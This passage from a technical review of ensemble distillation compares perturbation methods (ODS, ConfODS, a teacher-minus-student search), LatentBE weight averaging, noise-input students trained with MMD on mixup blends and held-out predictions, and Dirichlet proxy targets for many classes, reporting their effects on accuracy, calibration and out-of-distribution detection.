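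The controls used the smaller student and mostly the random-token noise, which had gained 0.015 nats on average over three runs. Adding the same noise without a teacher gained only 0.003 nats. When only the student received noisy text and learned the teacher's predictions for the clean text, about a third of the gain remained. This setup matches the usual practice in image distillation, which Englesson and Azizpour abandoned. When only the teacher received noisy text, about 90% of the gain remained, so most of the benefit came from the teacher's predictions on altered inputs.

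These predictions are also less certain, which could have been the real cause. Cai and colleagues tested this by softening the teacher's predictions on clean text to match the entropy of its predictions on noisy text. The softening gained at most 0.003 nats. Starting with a weaker teacher, whose predictions are worse in a similar way, did not help either.

Random noise worked for text, although it had failed on images. The results for different amounts of noise suggest why. For the larger student, noise that hardly changed the teacher's predictions helped much less than the best amount, and noise that raised the teacher's loss by 3.5 nats made the student worse than ordinary distillation did. The best amount was in between, and Cai and colleagues had to find it by trial. The image experiments fit the same pattern. Small Gaussian noise barely affects the teachers, adversarial steps spoil their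 predictions, and ODS produces a moderate change.

The noise also helped when the student read the same text 16 times, which is closer to image training, where a network sees each photograph hundreds of times. Cai and colleagues first tuned the baseline's weight decay, a standard protection against overfitting. The gain from adding noise was then 0.020 and 0.023 nats in two runs with a teacher, and 0.008 without one.

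One result doesn't fit the idea that the student learns how its teacher behaves around the training inputs. Cai and colleagues measured how much each model's prediction changes after a small step in the direction of the noise. The students' changes were almost uncorrelated with the teacher's (at most about 0.03), whether or not the students had trained with noise. The gain also did not require the teacher and student to receive the same noise. They suggest that varying targets keep the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions. In support of this, averaging the teacher's predictions over four noisy versions of the text reduced the gain from 0.012 to 0.008 nats, though this difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

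A student that benefits in this way has not necessarily matched its teacher's Jacobian. Similarly, ODS might improve NLL by making the targets more varied, even if the branches never learn the slopes of their own teachers. The language-model result is only suggestive, since the noise was random and much larger relative to the input. Measuring how each branch and its teacher respond to the same small step would test the interpretation directly on images.

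## Perturbing images where the teachers disagree and the student does not

ODS moves an image in a random direction that changes one member's output, regardless of whether the members then disagree or whether the student has already learned their disagreement there. In 2022, Nam and colleagues replaced the random direction with one that depends on both. They also merged the student's branches into a single network after training, so the finished student needs no more computation than an ordinary classifier.

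### Searching for missing disagreement

The method compares how much the teachers disagree about an image with how much the student's branches disagree about it. It measures both with $D(x)$, the average KL divergence over all pairs of predictions, which Wu and colleagues used to weight unlabeled inputs. The teacher diversity $D_T(x)$ is this average over the teachers' predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$, and the student diversity $D_S(x)$ is the same average over the branches' predictions $q_1,\dots,q_M$.

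Each training image then moves a small step in the direction that increases the difference fastest:

$$v\propto\nabla_x\big(D_T(x)-D_S(x)\big).$$

The members make new predictions for the altered image, and each branch learns to match its own member there, as with ODS.

Subtracting the student's diversity can change the direction of the perturbation. Suppose a step in direction A would raise both teacher and student diversity by 3 units, while a step in direction B would raise teacher diversity by 2 and leave student diversity unchanged. A method that used only teacher diversity would move the image mostly along A, where the student already matches the teachers' increase in disagreement. Teacher diversity minus student diversity has a slope of 0 along A and 2 along B, so the whole step goes along B. The student's gradient changes as the student improves, so the same image moves in new directions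 later in training.

Computing the full difference for four members and four branches would require gradients through all eight. Nam and colleagues instead draw one random pair $(i,j)$ for each step and use the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)-\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,q_j).$$

With four members there are 12 ordered pairs, all equally likely, so over many draws these gradients average to the gradient of the full difference.

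The search steps away from regions where the branches disagree more than the teachers, so it does not target the branches' excess disagreement for correction. It also compares only the amount of disagreement, not the classes involved. If two teachers are split between cat and dog while their branches are equally split between truck and frog, the difference is zero. The distillation loss would still correct the branches on such an image, but the search does not steer toward it.

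### Why the teachers need not share gradients

ODS assumes that one teacher's gradient is also useful for the others. In 2021, Nam and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by perturbing images with gradients from a network outside the ensemble, and the perturbations still increased disagreement among the ensemble's members. This supports the assumption for those networks but does not guarantee it for others.

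The new direction needs no such assumption because it comes from the disagreement itself. A two-class example shows the difference. Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be the amounts by which the correct logit leads in two teachers, let $g=z_i-z_j$ be the gap between them, and let $z$ and $p$ be their typical lead and probability for the correct class. For a small gap, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12p(1-p)g^2$, and its gradient is

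$$\nabla_x\mathrm{KL}\approx p(1-p)\Big[g\,\nabla_x g-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)g^2\,\nabla_x z\Big].$$

The term with $\nabla_x g$ widens the gap if the two teachers have different slopes. The other term lowers their shared confidence, so the gap has more effect on their probabilities after the softmax. ODS can do either only by chance. With two classes, half of its steps raise the chosen teacher's lead, and if the other teacher has a similar slope, the two then agree more. The gradient of the KL divergence always points towards more disagreement, and it vanishes only in special cases, such as when the two teachers make exactly the same prediction.

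One draw still covers only one pair, so a step that separates teachers 1 and 2 may not separate teachers 3 and 4, but later draws cover the other pairs. The step can also increase the difference in diversity by reducing the student's diversity instead of raising the teachers', though this matters little while the student's branches hardly disagree.

Nam and colleagues argued in 2021 that if the teachers' gradients had little in common, a perturbed image could make the teachers disagree completely and would then be of little use for distillation. The 2022 results, however, show no harm to accuracy on ordinary test images.

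### Averaging the branches into one network

The student, LatentBE, starts as a BatchEnsemble, whose branches share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer and differ by the factors $r_js_j^{\top}$. Each branch learns from a different teacher. After training, the branches' weights are averaged into one matrix,

$$\bar W=W\circ\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}r_js_j^{\top}\Big),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The finished network processes each image once instead of once per branch.

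Averaging the teachers' weights in this way would generally fail, because independently trained networks end up in separate regions of low loss. The branches are much closer together. Zamyatin and colleagues trained a small BatchEnsemble on handwritten digits, without distillation, and its branches' weight vectors had a cosine similarity of almost 1.

For branches this close, the averaged network approximates their average output. Write $\theta_j$ for the weights of branch $j$, $\bar\theta$ for the average weights and $\delta_j=\theta_j-\bar\theta$ for the deviation. The output of a branch is then

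$$f(x;\theta_j)\approx f(x;\bar\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\bar\theta)\cdot\delta_j .$$

The deviations sum to zero, so averaging over the branches removes the last term. But the branches differed because of that term. The finished student gives one prediction for each image, so its output shows no disagreement, however well its branches learned the teachers' disagreement during training.

As with average distillation, any benefit must show in the student's confidence. Someone who needs to tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones could keep the branches separate and accept the extra computation.

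### Results on ordinary test images

The ensembles again had four members. The "scaled" rows show results after temperature scaling, and the "Teacher minus student" column shows results for LatentBE with the new perturbation.

| | Average distillation | LatentBE, no perturbation | LatentBE, ConfODS | Teacher minus student | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
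| CIFAR-100, NLL | 1.038 | 0.993 | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.706 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 13.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, scaled NLL | 0.861 | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| CIFAR-100, scaled ECE | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
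| CIFAR-10, scaled NLL | 0.201 | 0.194 | 0.186 | 0.181 | 0.168 |

On CIFAR-100, the new perturbation closes 70% of the gap in NLL between the unperturbed LatentBE student and the ensemble. Weight averaging alone contributes much less, lowering NLL from 1.038 to 0.993.

Nam and colleagues also tried the teacher term without the student term, which gave an NLL of 0.861 on CIFAR-100. About two thirds of the improvement over ODS therefore comes from following the teachers' disagreement, and the rest comes from subtracting the student's.

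Much of the gain comes from correcting overconfidence. The perturbation lowers the CIFAR-100 student's NLL by 0.201 before temperature scaling, but by only 0.065 after it. Scaling alone gives a lower ECE (4.6%) than the perturbation alone (6.7%). However, scaling cannot provide the remaining NLL advantage or the half-point gain in accuracy.

Another group, Park and colleagues, has since compared LatentBE with a student that outputs a Gaussian distribution over logits. On CIFAR-100, LatentBE had an NLL of 1.011 and an ECE of 13.4%, while the Gaussian student had an NLL of 0.897 and an ECE of 9.5%. Their ensemble was as accurate as the one in the table, and their LatentBE figures are close to those of the unperturbed student. They describe only the weight averaging, so their comparison is probably weak evidence about the perturbation. It does suggest that averaging the branches is not enough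 to make a student well calibrated.

Park and colleagues also fine-tuned language models for three classification tasks. In all three, LatentBE had a higher NLL than an ensemble of separate small students that each copied one teacher. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, LatentBE's NLL was 0.924 and the ensemble's was 0.674.

### Why ConfODS helped less than in 2021

ConfODS was the main success of the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-100, but here it barely improves on a student trained on unperturbed images. The comparison below gives the NLL before and after adding ConfODS in both sets of experiments.

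| | NLL | NLL after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2021 | 0.252 → 0.211 | 0.188 → 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, 2022 | 0.263 → 0.223 | 0.194 → 0.186 |
| CIFAR-100, 2021 | 0.803 → 0.678 | 0.744 → 0.672 |
| CIFAR-100, 2022 | 0.993 → 0.955 | 0.837 → 0.840 |

On CIFAR-10, ConfODS has nearly the same effect in both studies. The results differ only on CIFAR-100, where the 2022 study used networks less than half as wide and trained them for 200 passes instead of 300. The distillation temperature also rose from 1 to 4.

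The student's smaller size may partly explain the weaker effect, since more varied inputs are harder to fit, but it is not enough on its own. In 2021 the perturbation also worked for narrower students of the wide CIFAR-100 teachers. For one of them, Nam and colleagues report that ConfODS lowered the NLL from 0.932 to 0.735. In 2022 the teachers were narrower too, and their gradients may have transferred less well to the student.

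Weight averaging might also discard something the branches learn from ConfODS. This seems unlikely to be the main cause, because on CIFAR-10 the averaged student gained as much as the student with separate branches.

The temperature is a more likely explanation. In the earlier example of two teachers whose correct logits lead by 8 and 6, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are almost equal until a perturbation exposes the difference. At a temperature of 4, the leads shrink to 2 and 1.5, and the probabilities are already 0.88 and 0.82 on the original image, so a perturbation exposes less that was hidden. The 2021 study had found a temperature of 4 unsuitable for CIFAR-100 but used it for CIFAR-10, where ConfODS helped only moderately.

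No experiment changed the temperature alone, so this remains a conjecture, but it matters when comparing the two perturbations. The 2022 results show that the new direction works much better in a setting where ConfODS is weak, but not that it would beat ConfODS in the 2021 setting, where ConfODS had already brought a four-branch student close to the ensemble.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

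The new perturbation also helps under dataset shift. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Nam and colleagues report an ECE of 11.4% for the ensemble, 34.1% for average distillation, 32.1% for LatentBE without perturbation, 32.6% with ConfODS and 20.8% with the new method. The new method closes a little over half of the gap between the unperturbed student and the ensemble. ConfODS closes none of it, although it had more than halved the error in 2021.

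Perturbation also lowered accuracy on these images, from 50.0% to 47.2%. A student can become better calibrated while losing accuracy if its confidence drops by more than its accuracy. That trade may be worthwhile for someone who wants a warning about doubtful predictions, but it does not make the student more robust to blur or noise.

Nam and colleagues state that further tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on two larger collections, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, support the method. For unfamiliar inputs, they again used street-number photographs and compared histograms of predictive entropy. They computed no AUROC, so, as in the 2021 study, higher entropy on street numbers does not establish better detection. The omission matters more for LatentBE than for a student with branches, because entropy is the only uncertainty measure LatentBE has left. An AUROC based on entropy would have shown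 directly whether the single network could still be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Training cost

Training took 1.6 hours for average distillation, 3.3 hours for LatentBE without perturbation and 5.3 hours for the new method. The first increase comes from training four branches, which uses less memory than training four separate networks but saves little time. Zamyatin and colleagues took 61 minutes to train a four-branch BatchEnsemble from labels, compared with 15 minutes for a single network and 75 minutes for four separate ones.

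The search takes the other two hours. Each step has to compute a gradient back to the pixels through two teachers and two branches before the teachers make the predictions that the student learns from.

Perturbing the images for only part of training might reduce this added time. In the language-model experiments by Cai and colleagues, students in most settings did best when only the first 30% to 50% of training used altered text, and blending tokens for 70% of training made the smaller student worse than one trained without a teacher. A similar schedule for images would save at least one of the two hours, but the best period might differ because the student term only becomes informative once the branches start to disagree.

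## Mixing training images and using held-out predictions

Gradient-based perturbation takes a lot of computation with a large ensemble. Penso and colleagues wanted to distill 120 networks for fields such as medical imaging, where even unlabeled images are hard to obtain. They blended pairs of training images in advance and recorded all 120 predictions for each blend. They also tried labeling each training image using only networks that had not been trained on it. Both experiments used a new kind of student.

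### A student that takes noise as an input

The student has the same design as one ensemble member, except that it takes three channels of Gaussian noise along with the image's three color channels. Its layers add more noise at five points. Each draw of noise gives a different classifier, so 120 draws can replace 120 members. With too little noise, the student became nearly a single fixed classifier.

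No draw corresponds to a particular member, so the loss has to compare the two groups as wholes. Penso and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two groups of samples are without assuming a shape for either. For a batch of images, let $P_i$ be the list of all probabilities that member $i$ predicts, and $Q_j$ the same list for the student's draw $j$. The loss is

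$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[k(P_i,P_j)+k(Q_i,Q_j)-2\,k(P_i,Q_j)\Big],$$

where the kernel $k$ measures similarity. The usual Gaussian kernel is $k(a,b)=e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$, with a length scale $\ell$. Take $\ell=1$, one image and two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If both of the student's draws give (0.5, 0.5), which is the correct average, the loss is 0.059. It falls to zero when the draws match the two members.

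Since each list covers a whole batch, the loss also depends on which predictions occur together. Suppose one member classifies two images as cats and another classifies both as dogs. A student whose draws always give one cat and one dog has the right spread for each image, but its loss is above zero. A Dirichlet student describes each image separately, so it cannot represent which predictions occur together.

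The student needs 44 megabytes of memory, compared with 5.1 gigabytes for the ensemble. Computing 120 draws from the student took 0.020 seconds, about four times as long as a single draw, while running the ensemble's 120 networks took 4.075 seconds.

*Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (2026) applies a noise-input student to weather forecasts, with a generative diffusion model as the teacher. The student also learns from real observations. Pulling every forecast toward the same observation could reduce their spread, so the loss compares observations only with the mean of the student's forecasts. Penso and colleagues' student avoids this problem because its loss uses no labels.

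### Blended images as transfer inputs

Mixup makes a new image as a weighted average of two training images,

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j .$$

In ordinary training, mixup blends the labels with the same weights as the images. Here the ensemble's predictions for the blended image replace the labels. The weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta($\alpha,\alpha$) distribution with $\alpha=0.2$, which mostly gives values near 0 or 1, so one photograph supplies at least 90% of the mixture in about two thirds of the blends.

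The members disagree more about these blends than about the training images, but less than about the test images. On CIFAR-100, two members choose the same class for 88.6% of the blends, compared with 97.5% of the training images and 72.0% of the test images. They agree on 95.2% of the blends for STL-10 and 88.1% for CIFAR-10.

Penso and colleagues also tried training students on images from a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic pictures. These students did not transfer well to real photographs, although generated inputs had helped Liu and colleagues' decision tree.

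### Results with and without mixup

The published version of the study adds an average-distilled student as a control. In the table, the first number comes from a student trained on the original images and the second from one trained on blends. A student's agreement is the chance that two of its sampled predictions are for the same class.

| | Accuracy | Agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, noise-input | 65.1% → 80.9% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 5.0% → 2.6% |
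| STL-10, Dirichlet | 72.2% → 78.4% | 99.9% → 100.0% | 12.0% → 7.7% |
| STL-10, average-distilled | 64.6% → 80.5% | – | 16.1% → 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-input | 92.6% → 93.7% | 99.2% → 93.7% | 1.9% → 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet | 90.4% → 90.8% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 6.8% → 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, average-distilled | 90.8% → 91.1% | – | 9.9% → 3.5% |
| CIFAR-100, noise-input | 68.3% → 74.6% | 97.6% → 88.2% | 9.6% → 2.1% |
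| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet | 71.2% → 68.8% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 14.5% → 15.9% |

On CIFAR-100, mixup helps the noise-input student in every respect. Its draws give different classes for 11.8% of the test images with mixup, up from 2.4% without it, but the ensemble's members disagree on 28.0%.

Mixup can improve accuracy a great deal without restoring any disagreement, as it did on STL-10. The noise-input student gains 16 points of accuracy while its agreement stays the same, and the average-distilled student, which cannot represent disagreement, gains just as much. The gain more likely comes from the number of inputs, since the ensemble trained on 4,000 images and the students learned from 100,000 blends of them. For CIFAR-100, there were 40,000 training images and 300,000 blends. Penso and colleagues did not compare the blends with an equally large set of cropped or flipped images, so part of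 the gain on CIFAR-100 may also come from quantity.

The table omits the average-distilled student on CIFAR-100 because Penso and colleagues report its results inconsistently. In one place they attribute an accuracy of 73.45% and an ECE of 3.83% to the student trained with mixup, and in another to the student trained without it. The other student's ECE is 13.72%, so mixup either greatly improved calibration or greatly worsened it.

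### The Dirichlet student's missing disagreement

The Dirichlet student's agreement stayed at practically 100% both with mixup and with the auxiliary datasets of real photographs. This result needs some explanation, because the students that Malinin and colleagues trained in 2019 had expressed useful knowledge uncertainty.

The agreement measure may be part of the explanation. Penso and colleagues do not describe how they computed agreement for these students. They presumably sampled predictions from the Dirichlet, because comparing its mean with itself would always give 100%, and one STL-10 student had 99.9%. But samples can agree on the top class and still differ in their probabilities. With concentrations of (80, 20) or (8,000, 2,000), nearly every sample favors the first class, yet knowledge uncertainty is about 100 times higher with (80, 20). A student with 100% agreement could therefore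 rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones by knowledge uncertainty.

The limits of the Dirichlet family explain little of the gap. In an appendix, Penso and colleagues fitted a Dirichlet directly to the ensemble's predictions for each test image and sampled from it. On CIFAR-100, the samples agreed 77.1% of the time and the real members 72.0%, so a well-trained Dirichlet student could have reproduced most of the ensemble's disagreement.

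These students probably trained poorly. With CIFAR-10 as auxiliary data, the CIFAR-100 student had an ECE of 21.4%, compared with 5.6% for the corresponding student in the 2019 study. The two studies used different networks, and Penso and colleagues chose their settings by validation accuracy, which can favor students with less disagreement. Their result shows that better inputs are not enough, but it is weak evidence against Dirichlet students in general.

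### Labels from networks that never saw the image

Held-out predictions can provide more varied targets for the original images, without blending them into new inputs. Penso and colleagues split the training set into ten folds and trained 12 networks on each combination of nine folds, for a total of 120. As targets for each image, they used only the predictions of the 12 networks that had not been trained on it.

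They also tried bagging, in which each network trains on a random resample that omits about 37% of the images. With 120 networks, about 44 can label each image without having trained on it. This table shows the results on CIFAR-100. "All members" means that every network labeled each training image, including the networks that had trained on it.

| Ensemble and transfer set | Members' agreement on the transfer set | Student's agreement on test images | Student's accuracy | Student's ECE |
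|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, training images | 97.5% | 97.6% | 68.3% | 9.6% |
| Original, 10,000 unused images | 70.7% | 87.2% | 54.1% | 1.4% |
| Original, blends | 88.6% | 88.2% | 74.6% | 2.1% |
| Ten folds, all members | 94.1% | 86.4% | 66.4% | 10.7% |
| Ten folds, held-out members | 79.0% | 80.4% | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Ten folds, blends | 86.6% | 84.5% | 75.0% | 1.6% |
| 120 resamples, all members | 80.0% | 76.9% | 69.1% | 3.0% |
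| 120 resamples, held-out members | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
| 120 resamples, blends | 74.2% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 3.2% |

The held-out predictions resembled the ensemble's predictions on test images. With ten folds, the held-out predictions were 74.5% accurate, compared with 77.7% for the full ensemble on test images. The held-out members agreed on 79.0% of images, while the full ensemble agreed on 72.8% of test images, probably because the 12 networks for each held-out image had all trained on the same nine folds. With 120 resamples, where every network had its own data, held-out and test agreement were almost equal, at 69.1% and 67.7%.

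Using only the held-out members of the ten-fold ensemble leaves the images unchanged, so this comparison isolates the effect of the targets. The student's ECE drops from 10.7% to 1.6% and its agreement moves closer to the ensemble's, but its accuracy rises by only 1.3 points. Stanton and colleagues found a similar result earlier when they distilled on an unused half of the data. Targets from networks that have memorized the images appear to harm calibration more than accuracy.

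The number of inputs seems to matter more for accuracy. Held-out labeling still provides only 50,000 inputs, and the student trained on them reaches 67.7%, compared with 75.0% for the student trained on blends. The student trained on 10,000 unused images reaches only 54.1%, which Penso and colleagues attribute to the small number of images. In practice, the number of held-out images available limits how well Park and colleagues' advice to use them for distillation can work.

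In this table, the disagreement in the transfer set largely determines how much disagreement the student shows on test images. In six of the nine rows, the agreement figures for the transfer set and the test images differ by about two points or less. The largest exception is the student trained on only 10,000 images.

With blends, the 120-resample ensemble passes on its disagreement to the student better than the original ensemble does. Its student has an agreement of 72.5%, close to the ensemble's 67.7%, while the original ensemble's student has 88.2%, compared with 72.0% for the ensemble itself. Switching to the 120-resample ensemble lowers the student's accuracy by only 0.3 points, but lowers the ensemble's from 77.8% to 75.2%. Penso and colleagues, who judge mainly by accuracy, prefer the original ensemble with blends.

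This combination failed on STL-10. The resampled members agreed on only 73.9% of the blends, yet their student had an agreement of 95.6% on test images and an ECE of 13.9%. The loss may be partly responsible. For STL-10, Penso and colleagues used a kernel with a length scale of 50 and batches of 64 images. Two lists of predictions for 64 images have a squared distance of at most 128, so the exponent in the usual Gaussian kernel never exceeds 128/5,000, or 0.026. Over such a small range the kernel is almost a straight line, and the loss reduces to

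$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{1}{\ell^2}\,\lVert\bar P-\bar Q\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar P$ and $\bar Q$ are the average lists. The student then learns little more than the ensemble's mean prediction. This cannot be the whole explanation, since a student that learned from held-out predictions for STL-10 had an agreement of 82.6%.

Penso and colleagues also suggest combining the two methods by applying mixup to held-out images, but they did not test this. With ten folds, one could blend two images from the same fold, and 12 networks would have seen neither of them. This would provide many inputs whose targets do not come from memorized images.

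### Street numbers and perturbed images

Penso and colleagues tested OOD detection with photographs of street numbers, using knowledge uncertainty as the score. They plotted how many unfamiliar images each student detected against how many ordinary images it wrongly flagged. They report that the noise-input student generally did best on all three datasets, but they give no AUROC. The students also differed in their outputs and transfer sets, so one cannot tell from the curves how much mixup contributed.

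The same study includes an independent test of the perturbations that Nam and colleagues used in 2021. These are the results for BatchEnsemble students on CIFAR-100:

| | Gaussian noise | ODS | ConfODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.4% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| Agreement | 86.0% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| ECE | 4.6% | 4.5% | 5.3% |

The differences are small, and the agreement figures for ODS and ConfODS vary by more than four points between runs. The three perturbations also performed alike on STL-10 and CIFAR-10. But ODS clearly beat Gaussian noise in Nam and colleagues' own CIFAR-100 experiments.

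The new runs were not a close replication. Memory limits restricted the students to eight branches for an ensemble of 120, and the batches to only 32 images. The members were also somewhat more diverse than usual on the training images, which may have left less disagreement for ODS to uncover. The runs included no unperturbed student, so the results don't show whether all three perturbations helped or none did. They do suggest that the advantage of ODS depends on the setup.

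On STL-10, the perturbed students' agreement (86.6% to 86.7%) was closer to the ensemble's 87.9% than the noise-input student's was, but their accuracy was about seven points lower. Agreement alone is a poor measure of success. Another method in the comparison had an agreement of 13% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing. Even a student that matches its ensemble's agreement rate may disagree about different images.

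### Whether mixup harms calibration

Training an ensemble with mixup can worsen its calibration. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, trained ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-100 with and without mixup. Mixup raised accuracy from 82.7% to 83.9%, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 2.1% to 9.4%. On corrupted images, however, it lowered ECE from 13.8% to 8.9%.

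They attribute the harm to the blended labels. A target such as 70% cat and 30% dog teaches a network to be less confident, which helps a single overconfident network. Averaging several networks lowers confidence again, so the ensemble ends up underconfident. On corrupted images, networks tend to be overconfident, so the lower confidence helps. In support, they show that softening the labels without blending images also harms ensembles. Their AugMix result fits this explanation less well, because AugMix alters images but keeps their labels, yet it raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ensemble from 2.1% to 5.1%.

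Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, showed why averaging lowers confidence. For two classes, let $p$ be the predicted probability of the first class and let $Y$ be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. Define

$$C(p)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)^2-p(1-p)\big],$$

which is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an ensemble's average,

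$$C(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_m C(p_m)-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[(p_i-p_j)^2\big].$$

The last term measures the members' disagreement. If every member is calibrated and any two of them differ, the average must be underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery saw this on CIFAR-100 without mixup. After they calibrated each network separately, the networks' average ECE was 2.1%, but their ensemble's was 13.2%.

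Their remedy is to average the members' predictions and then fit one temperature, which reduced the ensemble's ECE to 3.4%. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, it also reduced the ECE of an ensemble trained with mixup on only 1,000 images from 15.1% to 1.7%. Wen and colleagues instead apply mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. This lowered the CIFAR-100 ensemble's ECE from 9.4% to 5.2%, still above the 2.1% without mixup.

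The objection applies only indirectly to mixup in a transfer set. Penso and colleagues trained their ensemble on ordinary images, and the student learned the ensemble's predictions for the blends rather than blended labels. Their blending was also milder, with $\alpha=0.2$, while Wen and colleagues used $\alpha=1$, which makes all weights equally likely. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) reports that confidence falls rapidly as $\alpha$ increases. With the milder blending, the noise-input student's ECE improved on all three datasets.

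However, some of that improvement may have come from the student's failure to learn all of the ensemble's disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the student's ECE was 0.8% and the ensemble's was 5.6%. The ensemble was almost never wrong on its training images but still had an ECE of 6.4% on them, so it must have been underconfident there, and probably was on test images too. The student's draws agree more often than the ensemble's members do (93.7% against 86.1%), which makes the average of the draws more confident. A student that matched the ensemble's disagreement exactly could have had a worse ECE.

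Later work on mixup does not settle the question either. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes experiments in which training networks on a model's own predicted labels for unlabeled images harmed calibration, and adding mixup could improve it. This setup is closer to distillation than ordinary training is, but it involves no ensemble. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) notes that temperature scaling can worsen the calibration of networks trained with mixup, so comparisons made without temperature scaling may not hold once it is applied. Penso and colleagues do not report results for temperature-scaled students or for corrupted images. Their results therefore support mixed transfer inputs for ordinary test images, but not yet for calibration under dataset shift.

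## Keeping ordinary inputs and changing the student's output

The experiments so far suggest that the student loses the ensemble's disagreement mainly because of the transfer inputs. The student's output could also be a cause, if it is too hard to train or too limited to represent the members' predictions. In that case, a better output should preserve the disagreement even when the student learns only from ordinary training images. Several groups have designed new outputs since 2021. Whether their results support this explanation depends on the inputs they used for distillation.

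### Proxy targets for many classes

The Dirichlet students of 2019 handled up to 200 classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, tried the same loss on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and training did not even begin to converge. They traced the failure to the gradient of the loss with respect to a logit $z_k$,

$$\alpha_k\Big(\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi(\alpha_0)-\frac1M\sum_m\ln\pi_k^{(m)}\Big),$$

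whose last term is large when the members give a class a tiny probability. Suppose an untrained student has every concentration at 1, and every member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and splits the rest evenly. With 1,000 classes, the gradient has a size of 7.5 for the correct class and 8.6 for each of the other 999. The correct class supplies less than 0.1% of the total, compared with half in average distillation. The student therefore spends its training on how the members divide the last 0.0001 of probability among wrong classes.

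Ryabinin and colleagues replace the members' separate predictions with one target Dirichlet, the proxy. They build it from the ensemble's average $\bar p$ and a measure of disagreement $R$:

$$R(x)=\frac1M\sum_m\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_m),\qquad \beta_0=\frac{K-1}{2R(x)},\qquad \beta_k=\bar p_k\,\beta_0+1 .$$

$R$ is the knowledge uncertainty $U$ with the two distributions in each KL divergence swapped. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), $\beta_0$ is about 1. If they nearly agree and $R$ is 0.001, $\beta_0$ is 500. The student also adds 1 to its own concentrations, which keeps the loss stable. It can then match the ensemble's average exactly, whereas a Dirichlet fitted by maximum likelihood may distort that average.

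The loss is the KL divergence of the student's Dirichlet $q$ from the proxy. Up to a constant, it equals

$$\beta_0\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q}\Big[-\sum_k\bar p_k\ln\pi_k\Big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

The first term pulls the student toward the ensemble's average, and the second pulls it toward a flat Dirichlet. Where the members agree, $\beta_0$ is large and the student becomes certain. Where they disagree, the flat Dirichlet has more influence. Swapping the student and the proxy in the divergence brings back the large gradients from rare classes.

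The ImageNet experiment used an ensemble of ten members. The students learned only from the ImageNet training photographs, with random crops and horizontal flips, and without labels. The table gives expected calibration errors for ordinary and shifted images, then AUROCs for ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes.

| | Single network | Average-distilled | Dirichlet, proxy targets | Ensemble |
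|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary test images | 4.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| ECE, corrupted images | 11.3% | 5.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| ECE, artistic renditions | 21.3% | 16.1% | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| AUROC, total uncertainty | 50.7% | 48.4% | 52.0% | 54.6% |
| AUROC, knowledge uncertainty | – | – | 53.2% | 62.7% |

The new output improves calibration under dataset shift without any new inputs. Both students classify 40.6% of the corrupted images correctly, so accuracy does not explain the improvement.

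Detection on ImageNet-O is different, where the student that learned from ordinary photographs reached an AUROC of only 53.2%. Ryabinin and colleagues also computed the proxy directly from the ensemble's predictions for the test images, and its AUROC was 62.9%, as good as the ensemble's. A Dirichlet can therefore represent the useful part of the disagreement. The gap between the two scores suggests that the inputs are the problem, although a student with too little capacity could fail in the same way.

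The student's output mattered more in machine translation. The ensemble translated English into German, and the test was to recognize source sentences in the wrong language. The Dirichlet student's knowledge uncertainty had an AUROC of 70.9% for German sentences and 60.1% for French ones, compared with 82.4% and 73.6% for the ensemble. A student distilled from the ensemble's average prediction scored 35.4% and 15.6%, so it was usually more confident about the wrong language than about English. The Dirichlet student may have succeeded because many next words are plausible in a translation, so the ensemble's members may still differ on their training text.

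### A probability interval for each class

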